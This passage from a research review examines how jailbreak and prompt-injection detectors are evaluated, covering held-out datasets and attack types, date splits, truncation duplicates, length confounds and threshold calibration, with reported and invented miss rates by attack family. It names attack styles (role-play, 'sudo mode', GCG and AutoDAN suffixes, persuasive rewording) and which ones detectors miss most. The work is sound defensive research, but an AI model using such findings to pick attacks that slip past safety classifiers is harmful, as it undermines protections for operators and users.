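LODO still leaves similar attacks in the training data if another dataset contains them, so Fomin also held out whole categories. Accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71.1% under LODO to 44.6% when he left out AdvBench and HarmBench together, because training on either one had helped the probe on the other. Accuracy on jailbreaks fell only from 70.8% to 69.8%, but the probe had still trained on jailbreaks. The held-out category consisted of WildJailbreak and a multilingual dataset, and several mixed datasets that stayed in the training data also contain jailbreaks.

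In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) combined Shen and colleagues' collection with 78 jailbreaks from another study and fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, to separate jailbreaks from other prompts. Over 30 random train-test splits, it had an average AUROC of 0.997 and missed 1.7% of the jailbreaks. They then removed one type of jailbreak at a time from training and tested on that type.

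| Jailbreak type held out | AUROC | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|
| The model plays a character | 0.99 | 4% |
| The model pretends to be a superior model | 1.00 | 0% |
| The model enters an unrestricted "sudo" mode | 1.00 | 0% |
| The model simulates being jailbroken | 0.99 | 4% |
| The prompt makes an ethical appeal | 0.99 | 8% |

Hawkins and colleagues note that the three types in the middle of the table are closely related, so holding out one leaves two similar types in training. Ethical appeals are the most distinct type and had the highest miss rate, at 8%. This fits their conclusion that a detector does worse on less familiar strategies, but the evidence is thin. Only ten of the jailbreaks with known types were ethical appeals. A classifier assigned types to the other jailbreaks, and the paper does not report how many of those it labelled as ethical appeals, so the 8% could be just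 a few prompts.

The study's design makes the held-out types easier to detect than a truly new attack would be. A jailbreak can belong to more than one type, and the classifier that assigned the types made mistakes, so some examples of a held-out type probably stayed in training. The researchers also added reworded copies of prompts to their data, and they do not state whether each copy stayed on the same side of the split as its original. Most importantly, the regular prompts in training and testing came from the same platforms, so a detector that had learned what those prompts look like could flag a new type of jailbreak just because it looked different.

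*JailbreaksOverTime* describes a much harsher test of a Llama-3.2-3B detector fine-tuned on human-written jailbreaks. The detector caught over 99% of the human-written jailbreaks in the benchmark, but only 12% of 1,200 prompts with suffixes from GCG, an algorithm that appends strings of odd tokens, and 9% of 1,600 prompts from AutoDAN, another automated attack. Some of these prompts failed to produce harmful answers, but among those that succeeded, the detector still caught only 14% of the GCG prompts and 10% of the AutoDAN prompts.

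The two studies disagree less than they appear to from their numbers, because some attack types are much more alike than others. Role-play and "sudo mode" jailbreaks are both written in English by people and shared on the same websites, often with the same phrases about rules and restrictions. A GCG suffix has almost nothing in common with either. "Performance on unseen attack types" is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports how the new type differs from those in training.

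### Holding out later months

A split by date matches real use, where a detector trained on past prompts has to classify future ones. *JailbreaksOverTime* contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from February to December 2023. At a 0.1% false positive rate, a detector trained on the first month and then left unchanged went from missing 0.2% of jailbreaks to missing 5.5% over the next nine months.

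The later jailbreaks could simply have been harder to detect. To check this, the researchers compared the fixed detector with one they retrained every week, using its own predictions as labels. They tested both on the final month of data.

| Detector | Jailbreaks missed at 1% FPR | Jailbreaks missed at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the first month only | 2.5% | 5.5% |
| Retrained every week | 0.3% | 0.3% |

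Both rows use the same test prompts, so a harder test can't explain the difference. The retrained detector also had far more training data, but the extra data alone seems unlikely to explain it. Training the fixed detector on a month of data instead of a week raised its TPR over the whole period from 95.5% to only 96.9%, at a 0.3% FPR. With weekly retraining, the TPR was 99.8%. The exact size of the difference in the last month is uncertain, because it comes from a single training run and the fixed detector's TPR varied by about two points between runs.

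The 5.5% miss rate probably understates how often the fixed detector missed new jailbreaks. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from 76 templates, an average of 39 prompts per template. The researchers drew ten prompts a day, favouring templates that were popular or gaining votes on the website JailbreakChat, and paired each with a different harmful request. Many templates therefore appear in several months. If, for example, half of the last month's jailbreaks used templates from the first month and the detector caught all of those, it must have missed 11% of the rest.

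People do copy popular jailbreak templates, so the 5.5% may be a fair estimate for an operator who faces that mix, but it isn't an estimate for new templates. Prompt source also remains a confound at every date in the split, because the benign prompts come almost entirely from WildChat and the jailbreaks almost entirely from other sources. This may help explain why even the fixed detector missed so few jailbreaks.

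### Changing the benign prompts

Evaluators hold out attacks more often than benign prompts, but a new benign source can lower scores just as much. The entropy study, *What Intermediate Layers Know*, measures how consistently a model's uncertainty about the next token falls (or, for Gemma, rises) as it reads a prompt. Its attack sets are AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, which mostly contain harmful requests rather than jailbreaks. The table gives the average AUROC over the three sets.

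| Model | Benign prompts from UltraChat and WildJailbreak | Benign prompts from JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.941 | 0.348 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.941 | 0.347 |
| Gemma-7b | 0.759 | 0.436 |

The method doesn't train a classifier, so memorised training prompts can't explain the drop. Overlap in subject matter, which the researchers blame, can't explain all of it either, because complete overlap would give an AUROC of 0.5 and these values are lower. With Llama and StrongREJECT, the AUROC was 0.090, so the scores still separated the two groups well, but the benign prompt scored higher in 91% of pairs.

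A confound such as length could cause this reversal if the harmful requests were shorter than one benign set and longer than the other. The researchers acknowledge that prompt length affects entropy but leave a comparison with a length baseline to future work. Without that comparison, the 0.941 can't be taken as evidence that the method detects harmful intent.

Detectors that learn only from benign data have particular trouble with new benign sources. JailDAM, a jailbreak detector for models that accept images as well as text, learns what ordinary inputs look like and flags those that differ. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) notes that JailDAM's original test drew all its benign inputs from one dataset, MM-Vet v2, using 80% for training and 20% for testing. The paper retested JailDAM after adding benign inputs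 from other sources, including questions about medical images.

| Benign test inputs | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as in training | 0.913 | 94.9% | 97.6% |
| Unfamiliar datasets added | 0.706 | 56.9% | 94.5% |

JailDAM's recall barely changed, so it still flagged nearly all the attacks, but it also flagged many benign inputs that it had not trained on. Adding benign inputs lowers precision even if the false positive rate stays the same, though the ratio of attacks to benign inputs doesn't affect AUROC, which fell by 21 points.

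The researchers were promoting their own detector, so they had a reason to look for weaknesses in JailDAM. But they also built a version of JailDAM that learns from attacks as well as benign inputs, and it had an AUROC of 0.915 on their larger benchmark, compared with 0.789 for the original. This supports their explanation that a detector trained only on benign data confuses unfamiliar inputs with malicious ones.

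### A lost shortcut or a different problem?

A serious objection to reading these drops as evidence of shortcuts is that a held-out dataset may contain a different task or follow a different labeling rule. Even a detector that used no shortcuts would then lose accuracy. The malicious class in Fomin's collection includes harmful requests, jailbreaks, injections and password extraction. Holding out Mosscap therefore removes nearly every example of password extraction along with Mosscap's formatting.

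Labelling rules can differ greatly even for the same prompts. *JailbreaksOverTime* kept only about a third of the 2,674 prompts that Shen and colleagues' collection lists as jailbreaks. It included only reusable jailbreaks that work with any harmful request, and many of the rejected prompts were long role-play stories written to obtain one kind of explicit content. A detector that followed this narrower rule perfectly would have a recall of only about a third on these prompts under the original labels.

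If two labeling rules disagree on a share q of a dataset's prompts, a detector that follows one perfectly has an accuracy of 1 − q under the other. Such disagreement may have affected Jayavibhav, which had the largest gap in Fomin's comparison. Its held-out accuracy was 69.1% with the 8-billion-parameter Llama and between 68.3% and 68.7% in three tests with the 70-billion-parameter one. Conflicting labels would explain why the much larger model did no better, but so would a shortcut that both models learned from the other datasets.

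High accuracy with the dataset in training doesn't settle the matter. The 94.5% on Jayavibhav shows that a detector can predict its labels, but not whether it does so by learning the labelling rule or the dataset's quirks. Several other designs can separate the explanations:

- **Testing different detectors on the same prompts.** The comparison of fixed and retrained detectors in *JailbreaksOverTime* does this, and it rules out a harder test as the cause of the difference.
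- **Relabelling.** An evaluator can relabel a sample of the held-out dataset under the rule used for the training data. Any gain in accuracy comes from the difference between the rules.
- **Holding out a dataset but not its task.** Before holding out Mosscap, an evaluator could add password-extraction attempts from an unrelated source to the training data. If accuracy on Mosscap recovered, the missing task would explain much of the drop.
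- **Editing the suspected shortcut.** If email formatting is a shortcut, putting all the datasets into one format should lower the cross-validation score and raise the LODO score. A change of task or labelling rule would not produce this pattern.
- **Changing one class at a time.** The second JailDAM test mainly changed the benign inputs, so unfamiliar attacks can't explain the lower AUROC.

Suppose, as an invented example, that accuracy on a dataset is 97% when the dataset is in the training data and 75% when it is held out. Relabelling raises the held-out accuracy to 84%, so 9 of the 22 points came from the labelling rule. Adding attacks of the same kind from another source raises it to 91%, so another 7 points came from the lack of such attacks in the training data. Dataset shortcuts could explain at most the remaining 6 points, and some of those may come from copied or related prompts.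 The split would depend on the order of the steps, because the causes can interact.

Adding a few examples from the held-out data to training is an easier check, but its results are harder to interpret. The researchers who retested JailDAM tried their own detectors on multi-turn jailbreaks, which start with harmless requests and gradually become harmful. The detectors failed without any such examples in training but did much better with five to ten. This shows that the model's activations contained the necessary information and that this kind of detector could learn the task. But the examples came from the same dataset as the test prompts, so the detectors could just as easily have learned that dataset's style as the attack. Taking the examples from a different dataset of multi-turn jailbreaks would remove that doubt.

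## How do the confounds interact, and in what order should a detector be checked for them?

A control for one confound can create or hide another, so an evaluator who checks for each one separately can still get a misleading score. Several problems often occur in the same study. In 72 papers on language models and security, Evertz and colleagues found confirmed or likely truncation in 24, data leakage in 47 and spurious correlations in 22. These add up to 93 cases, so at least 11 papers must have two or more of the problems.

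### Truncation can create duplicates

Suppose a benchmark combines 50 long templates with 40 harmful requests to make 2,000 distinct prompts. A search for exact copies finds none. But the detector reads only the first 512 tokens, and every template is longer than that. The request comes last, so truncation removes it, and the detector receives only 50 distinct texts, each 40 times.

A random 80/20 split puts 1,600 of these prompts in training and 400 in the test set. The chance that all 39 other copies of a test prompt's text also land in the test set is about 0.2³⁹, or less than one in 10²⁷. Practically every test text therefore also appears in training, and a detector that had memorised the 50 texts would catch every attack.

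A near-duplicate search on the full prompts would probably find this overlap, because the templates make up most of each prompt. It could still miss prompts that share their first 512 tokens and then differ for thousands more. The search should therefore use the truncated text, and evaluators have to repeat it for each detector because the truncated text depends on the detector's length limit.

Keeping each template on one side of the split removes the overlap but leaves few independent test examples. With 40 templates in training and 10 in the test set, the 400 test prompts contain only 10 distinct texts. If the detector catches all the prompts from nine templates and misses those from the tenth, its TPR is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 55% to almost 100%. Treating the 400 prompts as independent would wrongly narrow the interval to about 87–93%.

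*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) documents a case in a related task, predicting which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The two conversations in each pair differ only in the final reply. Truncation cut this reply off long conversations, which made some pairs identical. In this case, that lowered the score: one probe's accuracy was 56.5% overall but 61.5% on the 7,351 pairs that still differed. An earlier version of the study also split the data by row, which put rows built from the same pair in both the training and test sets. The paper recommends counting identical inputs after truncation.

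### Length matching can change the mix of sources

Suppose an evaluator has 200 jailbreaks, 20 short and 180 long, and wants to match 1,000 benign prompts to them. The benign prompts come from a chatbot and a prompt-sharing website.

| Benign source | Short | Long | Expected number after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot messages | 760 | 40 | 55 |
| Prompt-sharing website | 40 | 160 | 145 |

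Matching raises the website's share of the benign set from 20% to about 73%, because most of the long benign prompts come from there. If the detector flags 2% of chatbot messages and 20% of website prompts, whatever their length, its FPR rises from 5.6% to about 15%. An evaluator could mistake this for evidence that the detector flags long prompts. Reporting the FPR for each source would prevent the mistake, since both rates stay the same. Matching within each source would also prevent it, but only if each source has enough long prompts.

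Padding a prompt can also change more than its length. *Confidently Wrong*, a study of prompt-injection detectors, surrounds harmless-sounding injected instructions with up to 600 characters of either ordinary document text or neutral padding. With 600 characters of each, ProtectAI v2's average score was 0.007 in document text and 0.600 in neutral padding, a difference that length can't explain. An evaluator who padded prompts to control for length could therefore get either result, depending on the filler.

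The benefit of removing a confound can also depend on the threshold. Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's tool outputs, leaving only the values. At the default threshold, PIGuard's FPR fell from 20.0% to 6.7% and its TPR hardly changed, so formatting had caused many of the false alarms. But its TPR at 1% FPR rose only from 2.1% to 3.0%, which is still too low to be useful.

### Why the threshold belongs in the audit

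Even after an evaluator removes every duplicate and matches every length, the threshold they choose can still fail on real traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues tested this with a perplexity filter and four detectors that use a model's internals (MTK, GradSafe, HiddenDetect and a linear probe). They ran each detector on four chat models, using twelve families of jailbreaks.

With thresholds set for a 5% FPR on 200 curated Dolly prompts, MTK flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of real users' ToxicChat prompts. On WildChat, the FPR exceeded 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. Calibrating on 200 prompts introduces some error, but chance alone should rarely push the FPR above about 9%. For MTK, thresholds set on equally small samples of ToxicChat gave lower FPRs than the Dolly thresholds did, so the small sample wasn't the main problem.

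An overlap in sources may be part of the explanation. MTK and the probe both use other Dolly prompts as benign reference examples. Dolly prompts receive lower scores than real-user prompts, which lowers the threshold and causes more false alarms on real traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues removed duplicate prompts, but that doesn't prevent this problem. The overlap can't explain everything, because the perplexity filter has no reference examples and also exceeded 5% on all four models.

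Dolly prompts and chatbot messages may well differ in length, but Tehabsim and colleagues did not analyse length, so these shifts aren't evidence for a length effect.

Setting the threshold on real-user prompts brought the FPR close to 5%, but MTK's average detection rate fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3. The table shows averages over the twelve attack families with thresholds set this way, and each range covers the four chat models.

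| Detector | AUROC | TPR at 5% FPR target | TPR at 1% FPR target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.912–0.962 | 55.4–74.2% | 12.5–36.9% |
| GradSafe | 0.786–0.947 | 35.0–69.7% | 17.8–22.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591–0.930 | 8.5–52.9% | 0.8–26.8% |
| Linear probe | 0.881–0.950 | 40.3–70.5% | 18.8–41.6% |
| Perplexity filter | 0.521–0.595 | 12.1–25.2% | 8.5–17.1% |

At the 1% target, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. MTK on Llama-3 had the highest AUROC, 0.962, but caught only 17.4%. Some of the detectors are adaptations of the published versions, so the table is not a fair ranking of methods.

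Averages also hide large differences between jailbreak families. On Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 for the suffix-based SAA jailbreaks. It caught 11.4% of them at an FPR of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%, a difference of only 11 false alarms among the 500 benign test prompts. The perplexity filter had the lowest average AUROC on three of the four models, yet it caught every SAA prompt at the 1% FPR target on three models.

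Tehabsim and colleagues also showed that shared templates can change detection even when no prompts overlap. They replaced 200 of MTK's malicious reference prompts with prompts built like SAA attacks, none from the test set, and recalculated the threshold. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. Replacing the same number with ordinary harmful prompts left SAA detection at 0.2%. On Mistral, however, the SAA-style prompts reduced SAA detection from 43.8% to 32.4% and average detection of the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%.

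### Carrying one threshold across datasets

*Confidently Wrong* tests how well the thresholds of three released injection detectors transfer across datasets. It sets each detector's threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate on 399 benign Deepset prompts, or about four false alarms, and keeps that threshold for the other datasets. The table shows the resulting false-positive rates.

| Benign prompts | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Prompt Guard 2 (22M) |
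|---|---|---|---|
| Deepset, used to set the threshold | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| From a jailbreak dataset | 1.3% | 16.6% | 19.6% |
| BIPIA documents | 39.7% | 14.5% | 2.7% |
| NotInject, harmless prompts with trigger words | 46.0% | 19.2% | 13.0% |

On the jailbreak dataset, the larger Prompt Guard 2 has an AUROC of 0.993, but at a threshold where it catches 99% of the attacks, it also flags one benign prompt in six.

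Changing the threshold doesn't always help. When injections in BIPIA documents changed the model's task without adding harmful content, the three detectors missed 69% to 97% of them at the original thresholds and 96% to 100% at thresholds set for a 1% FPR on BIPIA's own documents. Their AUROCs were only 0.42 to 0.63, so the main problem was how they ranked the inputs.

The paper also rules out truncation as a cause of the misses, but its check may have measured the wrong text. It lists 250 BIPIA inputs with a median of 19 tokens and a maximum of 206. By Liu's count, BIPIA contains exactly 250 attack texts, and the full BIPIA inputs in PIGuard's training data have a median of 715 characters, or very roughly 180 tokens, so the check probably covered only the attacks, without their documents. Most complete inputs should still fit within 512 tokens, but in any that don't, truncation would remove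 the attack first because it comes at the end.

*Confidently Wrong* takes its fixed threshold and near-duplicate search from the Gate AI evaluation by Goehausen and Sousa, which combines deduplication, LODO and one low-FPR threshold. Their detector, Gate, had a TPR of 95.4% and an F1 of 97.4% across 16 datasets of jailbreaks, harmful requests and injections, with a single threshold and a pooled FPR of 1.0%. About 73% of the prompts are attacks, so flagging every prompt would already give an F1 of 84.4%.

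These headline results come from ordinary five-fold cross-validation. Goehausen and Sousa use near-duplicate grouping and LODO only as separate diagnostics, so the 97.4% does not measure how well Gate performs on new templates or sources. Gate also ranks first on eight datasets, but its models had trained on other prompts from each of them. The competing scores come from other publications, and some of those detectors may never have trained on the dataset they were tested on. Goehausen and Sousa treat competitors' self-reported scores as upper bounds because of possible training overlap, and the same caution applies to Gate's own scores.

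Their length check flags a detector if the correlation between its scores and prompt length exceeds 0.3 in either direction. If attacks are longer than benign prompts in the test set, a perfect detector will fail this check. In the earlier example of long and short bands, length and label correlated at 0.8, so the scores of a detector that gave every attack 1 and every benign prompt 0 would also correlate with length at 0.8. Calculating the correlation separately for attacks and benign prompts avoids the problem.

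### An audit from start to finish

Suppose a developer trains a detector on 3,000 attacks and 3,000 benign prompts, and reports a TPR of 90% at 1% FPR from five-fold cross-validation. The detector reads only the first 512 tokens of each prompt. An auditor has the data and the training code. The table gives the TPR and FPR after each step of the audit. All numbers in this example are invented.

| Step | TPR | FPR | Main cost |
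|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the task | 95% | 1% | Reading prompts from every source |
| 2. Record lengths and truncation by class | 95% | 1% | Minutes of computing, plus checking by hand whether requests survive |
| 3. Deduplicate the text the detector reads | 84% | 1% | Five training runs and a smaller test set |
| 4. Run the length-only baseline | 84% | 1% | Almost none, unless long benign prompts are scarce |
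| 5. Hold out sources | 72% | 4% | Nine more training runs |
| 6. Set the threshold on realistic traffic | 48% | 1.1% | Access to private messages, and people to read some of them |
| 7. Report by attack family | 48% | 1.1% | Labelling the families, and collecting enough prompts for each |

The operator wants to catch jailbreaks in users' messages, but the attacks also include 400 harmful requests, of which the detector caught 240, and 200 indirect injections, of which it caught 180. Removing both groups leaves 2,400 jailbreaks, of which it caught 2,280, so its TPR rises from 90% to 95%.

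Next, the auditor counts tokens with the detector's tokenizer. Truncation affects 1,440 jailbreaks (60%) but only 150 benign prompts (5%). Flagging every input that fills the 512-token limit would therefore give an AUROC of 0.775. Truncation removes the harmful request from 1,000 of the 1,440 jailbreaks.

Those 1,000 prompts combine 25 templates with 40 requests, but the detector receives only 25 distinct texts. This leaves 1,425 distinct texts among the 2,400 jailbreaks. The detector had caught all 1,000 prompts, so counting each distinct text once lowers its TPR to 92%. When the auditor retrains it with all versions of a template in the same fold, the TPR falls further to 84%.

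Text searches can miss heavily reworded copies, so it helps to know which prompt each version came from. *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026) assigns each artificially added variant of a post to the same split as the original and discards the variants of posts in the validation and test sets. Its published counts imply that it discarded about 30% of the variants.

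The length-only baseline comes after deduplication because removing copies changes the lengths. Only 465 of the 1,425 remaining jailbreaks (33%) fill the limit, and the AUROC of a rule that flags every prompt that does drops from 0.775 to 0.638. Ranking prompts by token count gives an AUROC of 0.80. The detector does better, at 0.95, but it flags 21 of the 150 truncated benign prompts (14%) and only 9 of the other 2,850 (0.3%). Because there are only 150 truncated benign prompts, their true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 20%.

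The collection has five attack sources and four benign ones, so the auditor trains nine more detectors, each without one source. Before each run, the auditor removes from the training data any template that also occurs in the held-out source, since LODO would otherwise test on familiar attacks. The auditor sets each detector's threshold using benign prompts set aside from its training sources. The TPR on held-out attack sources is 72%, and the FPR on held-out benign sources is 4%. The auditor also has to check that the held-out sources follow the same labelling rule.

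To check the thresholds, the auditor uses 20,000 recent messages supplied by the operator. The thresholds from the previous step flag 6% of them. The auditor sets new thresholds on half of the messages and tests them on the other half, where the FPR is 1.1%. At the new thresholds, the TPR on unfamiliar attack sources falls to 48%.

Real traffic contains some jailbreaks, which can distort the threshold. If one message in a thousand is a jailbreak, 10,000 messages contain about ten, and these could take up a tenth of the 100 false alarms that a 1% FPR allows. The auditor only needs to read and label the few hundred messages with the highest scores, because those well below the threshold have little effect on it.

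The threshold must then stay fixed. *From Detection to Decision* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detection, uses separate sets of 2,000 and 1,000 examples for calibration and fixes all models, prompts and thresholds before the final test. Detectors being compared also need the same FPR target. *PIDS-Bench* tunes its own detectors' thresholds on validation data but leaves outside detectors at their defaults, so it compares F1, TPR and FPR only within each group. If the detector splits long messages into windows, the auditor should set the threshold on whole messages, because the number of windows affects the FPR. Szczepaniak and colleagues recommend reporting both the detection rate and which texts were used to set the threshold.

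Finally, the auditor breaks down the 48% by attack family.

| Attack family | Distinct texts | Caught | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play templates | 600 | 420 | 70% |
| Machine-generated suffixes | 300 | 180 | 60% |
| Encoded requests | 200 | 70 | 35% |
| Persuasive rewording | 325 | 14 | 4% |

The detector might be useful against role-play, but it offers almost no protection against persuasive rewording. TPR is less reliable for small families. The smallest family in Tehabsim and colleagues' study has 19 prompts, so one prompt changes its TPR by about five percentage points.

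The size of the drop at each step depends on the order of the steps. If the auditor had held out sources before grouping templates, some of the drop from removing familiar templates would have looked like a drop from unfamiliar sources.

### When the training data are secret

Auditors often can't inspect the training data. Of the fifteen detectors that Liu tested, only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs have enough public training data to search. Without the data and the training code, auditors can't regroup templates across folds or hold out sources. They can still do the other steps, including removing repeated texts within the test set.

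New test prompts are the best substitute. The auditor can write or collect templates after the detector's release and compare its catch rate on them with its rate on public templates from the same attack family, using prompts of similar length and the same new requests in both sets. If the detector catches 80% of the prompts with public templates and 55% of those with new ones, it may have trained on the public templates, or the new ones may be harder. If a second detector, whose training data are known to contain neither set, catches both equally often, the new templates are probably not much harder. Under either explanation, 55% is the better estimate for new templates of this kind.

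The developer could also search the training data for the auditor. The auditor would send a hash (a short code computed from the text) of each truncated test text, and the developer would report how many match. This keeps both datasets private, but it finds only exact copies and requires the auditor to trust the developer's answer.

False alarms are easier to measure because the operator already has the relevant inputs. For AI agents, Liu recommends running the detector on the agent's own tool outputs and counting the tasks it would block. ProtectAI v2 had a 30.1% FPR on AgentDojo but would have blocked 69.1% of the tasks, because a task fails if the detector flags any of its outputs.
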